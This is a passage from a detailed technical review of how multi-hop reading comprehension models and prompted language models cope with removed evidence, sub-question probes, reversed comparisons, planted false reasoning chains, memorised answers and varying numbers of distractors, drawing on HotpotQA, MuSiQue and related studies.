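If the Cold War paragraph is missing, a model that reasons in disconnected steps still finds India and then looks for a substitute for the missing information. One distractor dates the start of another war to 1950, and the model accepts it because it never compares 1950 with 1947. This version of the test is also fairer to models that already store facts, since a model that connects information has an advantage in judging what the text contains.

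XLNet's DiRe score on answers fell from 59.8 on the original data to 40.7 on the new data, after training on the matching probe in each case. The single-fact model's ordinary score fell from 67.4 to 44.1, which is still high for a model that cannot combine facts. This model chose "sufficient" whenever it had marked more than one paragraph as supporting.

Trivedi and colleagues also compared their method with AddDoc, the program that adds altered copies of gold paragraphs. Here the score covers answers and supporting sentences together, and a lower number means that XLNet could get less without both gold paragraphs:

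| Data | DiRe score (F1) |
|---|---|
| AddDoc | 47 |
| Sufficiency version | 36 |
| Both combined | 33 |

Removing evidence prevented more disconnected reasoning than adding false paragraphs did, and combining the two did slightly better than either alone. The comparison is not quite even, because the sufficiency version gives zero for a single wrong label, and a stricter rule lowers scores however a model reasons. The researchers partly addressed this by making three copies of each question, each missing a different distractor, and requiring the right output on all three. Scores barely fell, but the three copies are almost the same task, so this control doesn't measure how hard the sufficiency labels are.

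Some of the labels may also be wrong. One question asks which genre Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie both sing. A distractor about a song happens to call Diffie a country artist, so the evidence remains sufficient after his own paragraph has gone. Crowd workers found only 2 such stand-ins among 115 distractors, or 1.7%. From this, Trivedi and colleagues estimated how much a human reader would lose on exact match:

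expected loss = Σ P(k) / (k + 1)

P(k) is the probability that k of a question's eight distractors can stand in for a gold paragraph. With k such distractors, a reader has a 1 in (k + 1) chance of choosing the labelled paragraph and scoring in the ordinary test, and no chance of scoring in the new one. The formula gives a loss of about 6 points, compared with the observed loss of about 18 points for the models tested.

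The loss could be larger than that estimate. Finding 2 in 115 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, at which the same formula gives a loss of 18 points. The true rate is probably lower, but only a larger sample could rule out bad labels as a major part of the difficulty.

*FactCG* (2025) applies a similar test to models that check claims against a document. It removes one of the sentences needed to support each claim, so a model that connects the sentences should no longer accept the claim.

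### Right answers with wrong steps

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* classes tests like DiRe as external because they do not examine the steps between question and answer. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) examined these steps directly by testing whether multi-hop systems can answer the simpler questions inside a complex one. They used DecompRC's method to split each bridge question into two sub-questions. Human checkers then corrected faulty sub-questions and removed questions that did not need multi-hop reasoning, which left 1,000 questions.

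One of these questions asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days*, and a model correctly answered "1999". When asked which film it was, the model chose *True Lies*, a 1994 film mentioned in a distractor. It had probably found the year by looking near the words "Guns N' Roses".

Tang and colleagues tested DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, another graph-based system. They counted how often a system that got the whole question right then failed at least one of its two parts:

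| System | Whole question right (EM) | Of these, failed a part (exact match) | Failed a part (partial match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 58.1% | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| DecompRC | 63.1% | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| CogQA | 53.2% | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The last column uses a more lenient rule for all three questions. An answer counts as right if its F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when either answer contains the other. Without this rule, "City of Angels" would count as a failure when the reference is "City of Angels (film)". But the rule also accepts "chimpanzee" for "pygmy chimpanzee", so the true failure rate probably lies between the two columns.

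Not all of these failures are evidence of a shortcut. The second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question and names the bridge entity, so it should be easier. Yet DFGN got it wrong in 30% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly, as measured by exact match. Sensitivity to wording can explain these errors, but skipping the first step can't. DecompRC's results also suggest a cause other than a shortcut, because it was built to work by answering sub-questions and still got a sub-question wrong half the time. It may have tried to split the sub-questions again.

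The counts do contain a better test. If a system reaches its answers through the bridge entity, it should know that entity much more often when it gets the whole question right than when it gets it wrong. Under exact match, the difference is tiny:

| System | First part right when the whole is right | First part right when the whole is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 56% | 52% |
| DecompRC | 61% | 59% |
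| CogQA | 61% | 56% |

With partial matching, the differences grow to 7 to 11 points, which is still small for a step that the answer supposedly depends on. Random errors from odd wording would weaken the connection, but they would have to be very common to hide a strong connection.

This result fits what happened when the distractors changed, and it comes from questions that people had checked for multi-hop reasoning. However, a system can answer both sub-questions correctly and still use a cue to answer the whole question, which can't be detected from its three answers.

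*How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?* (2022) extends the approach to comparison questions about dates. Its models could compare two dates and subtract two numbers, but could not subtract one date from another. Choosing the earlier date doesn't require calculating the gap between them, so this failure is weaker evidence of a shortcut than failing to identify the film.

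Sub-questions can also be used to test prompted language models, and Bhuiya and colleagues ran the same probes on Llama 2. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) used MuSiQue, a later benchmark whose questions take two to four steps. They gave each model the correct sub-questions and asked it to answer them and to say which depended on which. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 on the dependencies but only 0.47 F1 on the answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.99 and 0.70. A model can evidently identify how the steps depend on each other without answering them correctly, although F1 also marks down correct answers that use different or extra words. The study doesn't report how often a model got the final answer right after a wrong step, the case that Tang and colleagues found revealing.

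### Reversing a comparison

Comparison questions allow a simpler change. Min, Zhong and colleagues changed "earlier" to "later" in questions such as whether Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf was born earlier. The paragraphs stay the same, and the right answer switches to the other name. A program reversed 665 questions this way.

The researchers scored each pair of questions by the lower of its two F1 scores and averaged the results. This joint F1 gives no credit to a model that names Virginia Woolf both times:

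| Model | Original | Reversed | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | 67.80 | 65.78 | 55.80 |
| Single-paragraph BERT | 54.65 | 32.49 | 19.27 |

If every question had two options, random guessing would score about 50 on the original questions, 50 on the reversed questions and 25 on the joint measure. BERT's joint score is below that. Its 54.65 on the original questions already looked like guessing, and its results on the reversed questions confirm that it was doing little comparison.

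The reason BERT scored far below chance on the reversed questions is less obvious. Some of the original questions ask which of two people has a certain property, such as having graduated from Harvard, and the reversed versions presumably ask which one does not. A model that looks for a paragraph matching "Harvard" would pick the same person for both questions and get the reversed one wrong.

DecompRC's lead comes partly from its design. It finds the two dates of birth with separate sub-questions, then applies a fixed rule, "which is smaller" or "which is greater", chosen according to words like "earlier" and "later", so reversing the question only switches the rule. The program that made the reversed questions used the same set of rules, so the test consists of comparisons that DecompRC was designed to recognise. A system without hand-written rules might interpret "later" just as well but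 would not have this advantage.

DecompRC's joint score was still 12 points below its score on the original questions. The two versions of a question apply opposite rules to the same two dates, so it should get both right or both wrong. The difference suggests that it sometimes answered by another route, such as the reader that handles unsplit questions, which is the same BERT network.

Reversal covers only 9% of the development questions and none of the bridge questions, where distractors matter most. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) covers more by breaking a question into steps, changing one step and generating a new question with a new answer. This produced about 8,500 examples from 70.2% of HotpotQA's development questions. Some of the generated questions are invalid, but checking an example by hand took a median of 31 seconds, much less work than writing one.

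## False reasoning chains shown to large language models

Most of the models tested so far were trained on HotpotQA questions, so they could learn what its distractors look like. A prompted language model instead gets the task in its prompt, usually with a few worked examples, and answers without such training. Bhuiya and colleagues start from the argument that such a model should therefore not rely on a benchmark's shortcuts. On another reading benchmark, they note, most questions that begin with "How many" can be answered with "2", a shortcut that a model will learn if it is trained on that benchmark's questions.

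The argument holds only for quirks that a model must learn through training. RoBERTa, for example, lost only 0.2 points on the re-drawn distractors when it had no training on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. But a prompted model or a person could notice that only one of the bonobo question's ten paragraphs describes an animal, and use that cue without any training on HotpotQA.

Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform. The differences between test conditions still help to explain why a prompted model fails.

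### Older tests on Llama 2 and Mixtral

They began with AddDoc, which adds altered copies of the paragraph that contains the answer. On its first 2,000 questions, the F1 scores were:

| Model | Original distractors | AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |

Jiang and Bansal's one-hop model lost 15.65 points of exact match when tested with the same kind of paragraph. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that any shortcuts these language models take must be less obvious than matching words. The models may instead have rejected the false paragraphs because of oddities such as "Delhi, Maharashtra".

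Removing a gold paragraph gave a less favorable result. Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2 F1 on 5,000 questions without the paragraph that introduces the bridge entity. It scored 68.7 with nothing removed, but on a set of 4,174 questions, so the two sets don't match one to one. The same model scored only 50.3 on the unaltered AddDoc questions, so its score depends heavily on the sample and the prompt. The 44.2 is therefore more reliable than the size of the drop.

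Bhuiya and colleagues treat the 44.2 as evidence of shortcuts. However, a model trained on Wikipedia may be able to answer from its training data alone, and they did not test Llama 2 with all the paragraphs removed.

They also gave Llama-2-13B the 1,000 questions that Tang and colleagues had split into two sub-questions each:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Whole question and both parts right | 41.4% |
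| Whole question right, at least one part wrong | 10.7% |
| Whole question wrong, both parts right | 25.0% |
| Whole question wrong, at least one part wrong | 22.9% |

Of the questions the model answered correctly, about 21% (10.7 out of 52.1) had a part that it failed. For the fine-tuned systems of 2020, the figure was between 38% and 49% under the more lenient of Tang and colleagues' two rules. Some of this improvement comes from scoring, because Bhuiya and colleagues accept any answer with an F1 above 0.5, which is looser than the older rule.

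The 25% in the third row is the bigger problem for Llama-2-13B. When the model could answer both parts, it still got the whole question wrong 38% of the time. A shortcut can't explain these errors, because a shortcut produces right answers. The model evidently had trouble combining two facts even when it could find each of them.

### How to build a false chain

AddDoc's paragraphs support only the last step of the reasoning. Bhuiya and colleagues wanted false paragraphs that support every step and still lead to a wrong answer. Their main example asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The method works like this:

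1. Take the two sub-questions. One asks in which arena the team played its home games, and the other asks how many people that arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, can seat.
2. Find a detail to change. A program that analyses grammar identifies what the first sub-question asks for, the arena, and leaves that alone. It then looks for words that modify something else, and finds "home".
3. Replace the detail. For an ordinary word, RoBERTa suggests ten others that fit the gap, and the program keeps those that differ enough in meaning but still sound plausible. Here it chooses "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type.
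4. Blank out the Colisée in the second sub-question and give both altered sub-questions to GPT-4. It writes two short paragraphs in the style of Wikipedia. One reports that the Maineiacs played their *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other that the Maple Leaf Arena holds 4,500 spectators.
5. Put these two paragraphs in place of two of the eight distractors.

The Colisée's paragraph still contains the right answer, 3,677 seats. But a model that looks for an arena's capacity now finds two capacities. A model that correctly starts with the team also finds two arenas, and only the word "home" in the question distinguishes them.

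A model misled by an AddDoc distractor has probably skipped the first reasoning step. A model that answers "4,500" may instead have taken both steps, from the team to an arena and from the arena to its capacity, but overlooked one word. This wrong answer therefore does not show that the model avoided multi-hop reasoning.

The method produced 547 examples with a changed name and 132 with another changed detail. The researchers read 100 from the first group and found no contradictions with the gold paragraphs. They read all 132 in the second group and removed 13. The false paragraphs average 81 words, compared with 96 for real ones, so extra length can't explain any fall in score.

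### What the false chains did to the scores

For comparison, Bhuiya and colleagues included Longformer, a smaller model designed for long texts, which they had trained on HotpotQA in the usual way. The prompted models worked through each question in steps before answering. One of the worked examples in their prompt was the Corliss Archer question, already split into its two parts. The F1 scores, averaged over versions with two and with four false paragraphs, were:

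| Model | Original distractors | False paragraphs | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 | 26% |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 21% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 | 32% |
| Longformer (fine-tuned) | 82.1 | 62.2 | 19.9 | 24% |

The last column most directly addresses the argument about training. As a group, the prompted models were no more robust than Longformer, which had been trained on HotpotQA's questions. Two lost a larger share of their score than Longformer, one lost slightly more, and one lost slightly less.

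Four false paragraphs, which make two chains, lowered scores more than two paragraphs did. With four, GPT-3.5's score fell from 78.5 to 43.1. That loss of 35.4 points, or 45% of its score, was the study's largest in points.

GPT-4, then the strongest model on a public leaderboard, was more robust. Its score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. To save money, the researchers tested it on only 250 questions, so each of these scores could easily be off by several points. GPT-4 had itself written the paragraphs that misled it. In one case, it correctly named Adam Dawes as the creator of a 2003 remake of the arcade game *Spy Hunter*, but switched to "Jonathan Fields" after a false paragraph said that a person of that name had remade *Road Blaster* in 2003. The question specified a game by Bally Midway, while the false paragraph credited *Road Blaster*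 to Atari.

Changing the prompting method helped Llama-2-13B only slightly. On one set of questions with two false paragraphs, it scored 20.4. Its score rose to 23.9 when it produced several answers and took the most common, and to 21.5 with a modified set of instructions. The same instructions lowered Llama-2-70B's score from 34.4 to 29.8.

### Linked and unlinked paragraphs

Did the models fall for the false *chain*, or just for false paragraphs that resemble the right ones? To test this, Bhuiya and colleagues also mixed false paragraphs from different chains. A model might then read that the Maineiacs played their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and, in another paragraph, learn the capacity of some third arena, with nothing to connect the two. In a further version, all the false paragraphs came from the second sub-question, so nothing misled the model about the first step. These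 are the F1 points lost in each case, rounded:

| Model | Linked | Unlinked, both steps | Second step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 25 | 16 |
| Longformer (fine-tuned) | 18 | 23 | 24 |

Linked paragraphs lowered scores more than unlinked ones for three of the four prompted models, as the researchers expected. But for every model except Llama-2-13B, unlinked paragraphs alone caused most of the loss. Llama-2-70B lost 13 points with unlinked paragraphs and only about 3 more with linked ones. For GPT-3.5, the link made no real difference. The comparison is rough because the linked and unlinked groups contain different questions, and Llama-2-70B scored 65.3 on one group and 71.6 on the other before any paragraphs were changed.

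Longformer shows the opposite pattern. Its performance dropped most when every false paragraph resembled the one with the answer, which is consistent with a model that relies on matching words and answer types and makes little use of the first reasoning step.

The last column also helps to explain the AddDoc result. False paragraphs about the second step alone are close to what AddDoc produces, but they lowered the prompted models' scores by 8 to 16 points, while AddDoc had not lowered them at all. So false paragraphs that stand alone can mislead these models. The more likely explanation for the AddDoc result is that GPT-4 writes more believable text than a program that swaps single words. GPT-4's paragraphs also repeat most of the details in the question, while AddDoc's repeat only those that were in the original answer paragraph.

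### Are people unaffected?

Bhuiya and colleagues say their false paragraphs are not an issue for people, based on a study in which five participants answered the same 49 questions. Participants saw only the sentences that HotpotQA marks as evidence and the sentences from the false paragraphs that contained a false answer, rather than ten paragraphs. They chose from four or five options.

On average, the participants got 70.6% of the questions right. The researchers prefer a combined score of 84.6%, which gives a question full marks if most of the participants got it right and half marks for some close votes. They also report that at least one participant gave the correct answer on 95.9% of the questions.

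The combined score reflects the effect of voting more than the readers' ability. If five people are each right 70.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time, whereas each language model was scored on a single answer. The 95.9% is even weaker evidence of ability, since at least one of five people guessing at random would be right on about 70% of questions.

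The study also had no control group. To show that the false sentences do no harm, the researchers needed people to answer the same questions with ordinary distractors, as Jia and Liang did when testing their misleading sentences on SQuAD. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the missing 29.4% is due to the false paragraphs. Some of it comes from the marking, which counted an answer as wrong whenever the participant reported a contradiction in the text. On each of five questions, two of the five participants reported one. The researchers rechecked those questions and found a real contradiction in one of them.

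The study gives some support to the claim that the questions still have one right answer, but it doesn't show that people are unaffected. Participants had an easier task than the models, with the relevant sentences already picked out, and still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Some said that finding the right answer was "a bit tricky".

### Answering from memory

If these tests are repeated on newer models, the models may already have learned the answers before they are given any paragraphs, a problem that hardly mattered in 2019. HotpotQA's facts come from Wikipedia, which language models are trained on, and its questions and development answers have been public since 2018.

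The simplest check is a closed-book test, in which a model gets the question and nothing else. *LastingBench* (2025), *Hi-Q* (2026) and *GRASP* all report such tests on HotpotQA and on the later benchmark MuSiQue. These are the exact-match scores without any paragraphs:

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 9 | *LastingBench* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 14 | *LastingBench* |
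| GPT-4o | 41 | 27 | *LastingBench* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4 | 13.1 | *Hi-Q* |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 25.0 | *Hi-Q* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5 | 17.8 | *GRASP* |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.2 F1 on HotpotQA without reading anything. The first model that Yang and colleagues tested scored 58.99 F1 when given all ten paragraphs. Even with the search system described in *GRASP*, Gemini 3 Flash reached only 77.2 F1, so it achieved more than two thirds of its best score from memory alone.

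Not all of this is memory, since blind guessing on comparison questions could contribute up to ten points. But guessing can't produce 40.

*LastingBench* attributes these scores to leakage, meaning that the models had memorised parts of the benchmark. A closed-book score can't establish this, because a model that correctly states when Thom Yorke was born may have learned it from HotpotQA, Wikipedia or an article about Radiohead. The lower scores on MuSiQue don't establish leakage either, because its questions are harder and require a model to recall more facts.

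Reproducing test questions is stronger evidence of contamination than answering them correctly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. When the researchers gave the model a few multiple-choice science questions, its output included other questions that matched the benchmark's test set. A model could hardly do that without having seen the questions, but it could answer a HotpotQA question correctly without having seen HotpotQA.

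For most purposes the source of the knowledge doesn't matter, because either way the model can answer without combining paragraphs. A remembered answer looks like a shortcut when an experimenter removes a gold paragraph, but like careful reading when the experimenter adds false paragraphs. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions from memory, whatever the paragraphs contain, and a false chain lowers its overall score by 14 points. The whole loss must come from the other 60% of questions, so the score on those falls by about 23 points.

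Models can keep to an answer they remember even when told to trust documents that contradict it. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took HotpotQA questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, and changed the passage containing the answer so that it supported a specific wrong answer. They also told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer in only 18% to 26% of cases, depending on where in the passage it appeared, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16% to 29%. When the instructions allowed the models to prefer their own knowledge, the rates fell to between 6% and 16%.

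These figures leave out cases where a model gave some other wrong answer, and human checkers found fault with 14% of a sample of the HotpotQA edits. Even so, the models usually did not adopt an answer that the text they were given supported. A false chain like the one about the Maple Leaf Arena gives a model much less reason to change its answer, because it leaves the true paragraph in place. A current model that is not misled by such a chain on HotpotQA may be using the paragraphs correctly, or it may be recalling the answer from training.

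### Invented facts and false chains in CRiT-QA

One way to rule out memory is to change the facts so that the paragraphs describe a fictional world, because a model can't have learned the answer in training. Yun, Kwon and Kim (July 2026) combined this idea with false chains in *CRiT-QA*, which they built from MuSiQue.

They give the example of a question about who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A language model answered "Mike Medavoy" with no paragraphs at all. In *CRiT-QA*, a question like this goes through four stages, each carried out by a language model:

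1. It turns the reasoning into a chain of facts. *UHF* was distributed by a certain company, and that company was founded by a certain person.
2. It replaces the company and the founder with invented ones but keeps the film and the relations, so the original question still makes sense.
3. It rewrites the gold paragraphs to match. The right answer is now the invented founder.
4. It builds one false chain for each step of the question. The first goes wrong at the first step, the second at the second step, and so on. Each false name has the same type as the name it replaces, but the relation is different, and every new false fact gets its own paragraph.

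Yun and colleagues tested ten models and told them to answer only from the paragraphs. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | CRiT-QA | CRiT-QA, two steps | CRiT-QA, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longchat-13B | 44.4 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 22.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.6 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5 | 47.4 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 | 47.0 | 31.3 | 35.6 | 23.6 |
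| GPT-3.5 | 72.9 | 55.3 | 40.5 | 44.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 63.7 | 48.5 | 52.8 | 36.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.9 | 63.6 | 37.5 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3 | 69.4 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 49.0 | 52.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 46.5 |

The newest of these are from 2025, so stronger models have since appeared. The gap between HotpotQA and *CRiT-QA* is large for every model, but the two benchmarks differ in much more than their distractors, and Yun and colleagues warn against a strict comparison. MuSiQue is the better baseline because it has the same questions as *CRiT-QA*.

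For two of the models, the researchers also added the changes one at a time:

| Paragraphs given | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| True gold paragraphs | 47.4 | 74.0 |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 31.2 | 62.0 |
| The same, with false chains added | 25.2 | 57.3 |
| None | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last row confirms that the invented facts keep the models from answering from memory. Without paragraphs, neither model got any answer exactly right, whereas Gemini 3 Flash got 17.8% exactly right on the real MuSiQue.

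The false chains did less harm than the invented facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12.0 points when the facts changed and another 4.7 when the false chains were added, which left it at 57.3. However, the main results give its final score as 53.9. That figure is probably the right one for the full test, because the separate scores by number of steps are all below 57.3. If so, the false chains lowered Gemini's score by 8.1 points, still less than the drop from the invented facts.

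Yun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of reading invented facts to their conflict with what the model already knows. Part of the 74.0 on MuSiQue presumably came from memory, so the 62.0 may be a more accurate measure of reading. But a language model also rewrote the paragraphs, and if it sometimes left out a link between two facts, the question became harder or impossible to answer. The researchers describe no human check of the rewritten text, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

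The false chains in *CRiT-QA* may have been relatively mild because they change the relation itself, whereas the false paragraph in the Maineiacs example differs from the question by only one minor word. A false chain for the *UHF* question might go through a company that worked on the film but did not distribute it, and a model that understands "distributed" can discard that chain.

Scores fell as questions required more reasoning steps, and Yun and colleagues attribute this partly to the build-up of false chains. Their design can't separate the two effects, because a two-step question comes with two false chains, which need up to three extra paragraphs, and a four-step question comes with four, which need up to ten. Questions with more steps are harder even without planted chains. The system in *GRASP*, which faced none, got 57% of two-step MuSiQue questions exactly right and 35% of four-step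 ones, even counting only those for which it had planned the correct number of steps.

### Misleading text and the reasoning models of 2025

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer might be expected to notice a detail like "home". Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested several on MuSiQue questions with misleading text that a language model had written for each question. The text was not designed as a linked chain, so this is a test of resistance to misleading material in general. As a control, they also used a random document, taken from a collection based on HotpotQA:

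| Model | No distractor | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors but lost 50 points when the misleading text was added. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13 points, 11 of which it lost with any extra document, relevant or not. A high score without distractors therefore did not predict robustness. Lee and colleagues also found that, across their tests with distractors, accuracy declined as the models' reasoning got longer.

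The same Gemini model lost 50 points with one kind of text and only 5 to 8 with the false chains in *CRiT-QA*, so the two kinds must differ in some important way. One difference may be whether the text contradicts the facts needed to answer the question. A paragraph can mislead by making a false claim about exactly what the question asks, or by making a claim about something close to it. The Maple Leaf Arena paragraphs are meant to do the latter, since they describe playoff games and don't contradict the facts about home games.

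Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *MisleadQA*. For each multiple-choice question, they wrote one passage that is true but about the wrong year, place or person, and one that is about the right thing but false. Both point to the same wrong answer. They tested six open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, using questions that each model could answer unaided:

| Passages given | Near miss | False claim |
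|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading passage and correct passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

The percentages show how often a model switched to the wrong answer. When the correct passage was also present, a near miss almost never caused a switch, but a contradictory claim still did about one time in five.

This makes the losses of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 look surprisingly large, since their false paragraphs only nearly matched the question and the correct paragraphs were always present. Part of the difference must come from the questions. Each *MisleadQA* question depends on a single fact that the model already knew, while a HotpotQA question requires two facts, and the model may not know either of them and can make a mistake on each. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are also older models.

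Hidden contradictions are a less likely cause. Bhuiya and colleagues, with help from their study's participants, found one real contradiction in 49 questions. Even if one question in ten had a contradiction, and each contradiction misled a model as often as the false claims in *MisleadQA* did, the average score would fall by only about two points.

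## Varying the number, relevance and position of distractors

Bhuiya and colleagues found that four false paragraphs lowered scores more than two did, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether another four would lower scores by the same amount again. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 changed the distractors in many small steps and measured the score at each step.

### Raising the share of hard distractors

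*The First Drop of Ink* has the most steps. The researchers placed a gold passage in a context of fixed length, between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and filled the rest with passages of about 100 to 150 tokens. The filler came in three grades:

- **Easy:** a few sentences about green grass and a blue sky, repeated over and over.
- **Random:** arbitrary passages from Wikipedia.
- **Hard:** Wikipedia passages that a search for the question returned. The search used BM25, which matches words much as TF-IDF does, and GPT-4o-mini screened out passages that contained the answer.

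They raised the share of hard passages from 0% to 100% and filled the rest with either easy or random passages. The questions came from HotpotQA and three mostly single-hop datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA), with 200 questions for each setting. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, because string matching had rejected correct answers to 36 of 200 HotpotQA questions.

These are the percentages of correct answers on HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens:

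| Model | Other filler | 0% hard | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Easy | 90.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 70.0 | 60.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 68.5 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Easy | 51.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Random | 69.0 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 49.0 | 51.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 24.5 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
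| Llama-3.2-1B | Random | 26.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 18.0 |

With easy filler, the first 10% of hard passages caused most of the loss. They accounted for 14 of the 21 points Qwen3-Next lost and all of Llama-3.1-8B's loss. If every hard passage did equal harm, they would account for only a tenth. The other three datasets gave similar curves.

That first step involves many hard passages. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about a thousand passages, so 10% is about a hundred. Even 1% is about ten, slightly more than HotpotQA's eight distractors, and those ten lowered Qwen3-Next's score by 5.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 10.

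In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave a model all the gold passages for a MuSiQue question and then added one irrelevant passage. Performance fell by more than 26% on two-step questions, 13.5% on three-step questions and 14.4% on four-step questions, and a second irrelevant passage lowered it further. Their system writes its answers with Flan-T5-XL, a model from 2022, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to newer models.

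In the lower half of the table, Qwen3-Next scored 69.0 when every distractor was random filler and 69.5 when every distractor was hard. Nearly the whole loss came from replacing the repeated sentences with real text, whatever the text was about. On the other three datasets, by contrast, the same model scored almost as well with random filler as with easy filler, and lost between 11 and 16 points when hard passages replaced the random filler.

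The difference may arise because a single-hop question usually names the thing its gold passage is about, which makes random passages easy to rule out. The bonobo question doesn't, so a model that just looks for an animal would probably find many among a thousand random passages, perhaps more than among BM25's results.

This is hard to settle because the paper describes a single gold passage per question, even for HotpotQA, and doesn't explain what happened to the other gold paragraph. If the researchers kept only the paragraph with the answer, no model could follow the link between the two, and the HotpotQA scores measure how well models use cues from a single paragraph when it is placed among distractors.

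### Why the curve flattens

The researchers explain the curve by how a language model distributes attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text as it produces an answer. If a share p of the distractors is hard, the gold passage receives

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

of the attention. Here a is the total pull of the distractors if all of them were easy, b is the pull if all were hard, and c is the pull of the question and instructions. Each pull depends on how far a passage's raw attention score falls below that of the gold passage:

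a = T·e^(−Δₑ) and b = T·e^(−Δₕ)

T is the number of distractor tokens, Δₑ is the shortfall in raw score for easy passages, and Δₕ is the smaller shortfall for hard ones. Attention depends exponentially on raw score, so a modest difference in scores becomes a large difference in attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δₑ exceeded Δₕ by 5.83 on average, so one hard token received about as much attention as 340 easy ones (e^5.83 ≈ 340). When 10% of the distractors are hard, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors, and adding more hard ones changes little.

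The formula predicts the right shape, but accuracy doesn't closely follow attention. With a constant gap of 5.83, attention on the gold passage should fall roughly another tenfold as the share of hard distractors rises from 10% to 100%, yet Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA didn't fall. The researchers also tried to sharpen the model's attention by dividing its raw scores by 0.9, which should have favoured the gold passage. Accuracy was lower at every share of hard distractors, which they attribute to the model never having trained with that setting.

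A simpler explanation would fit the same curve. For single-paragraph BERT, only the strongest distractor mattered. The strongest of a hundred hard passages is usually almost as strong as the strongest of a thousand, so adding the other nine hundred makes little difference. This would also help explain why BERT scored only about seven points lower with 500 unselected distractors than with eight selected ones. The accuracy curves are consistent with both explanations.

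### Length and relevance

Adding distractors usually makes a text longer as well as more confusing. A graded design can change one and hold the other still. Here is Qwen3-Next on HotpotQA again:

| Distractors | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All easy | 88.5 | 90.0 |
| All random | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| All hard | 81.5 | 69.0 |

Length alone did not hurt this model, which scored as well with 128,000 tokens of easy filler about green grass as with 4,000. Hard passages lowered its score by 7 points in the short context and 21 in the long one, so a test at only one length would have misled readers about how much relevance matters. Length alone did hurt the smaller models, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.5 to 70.0 with only easy filler.

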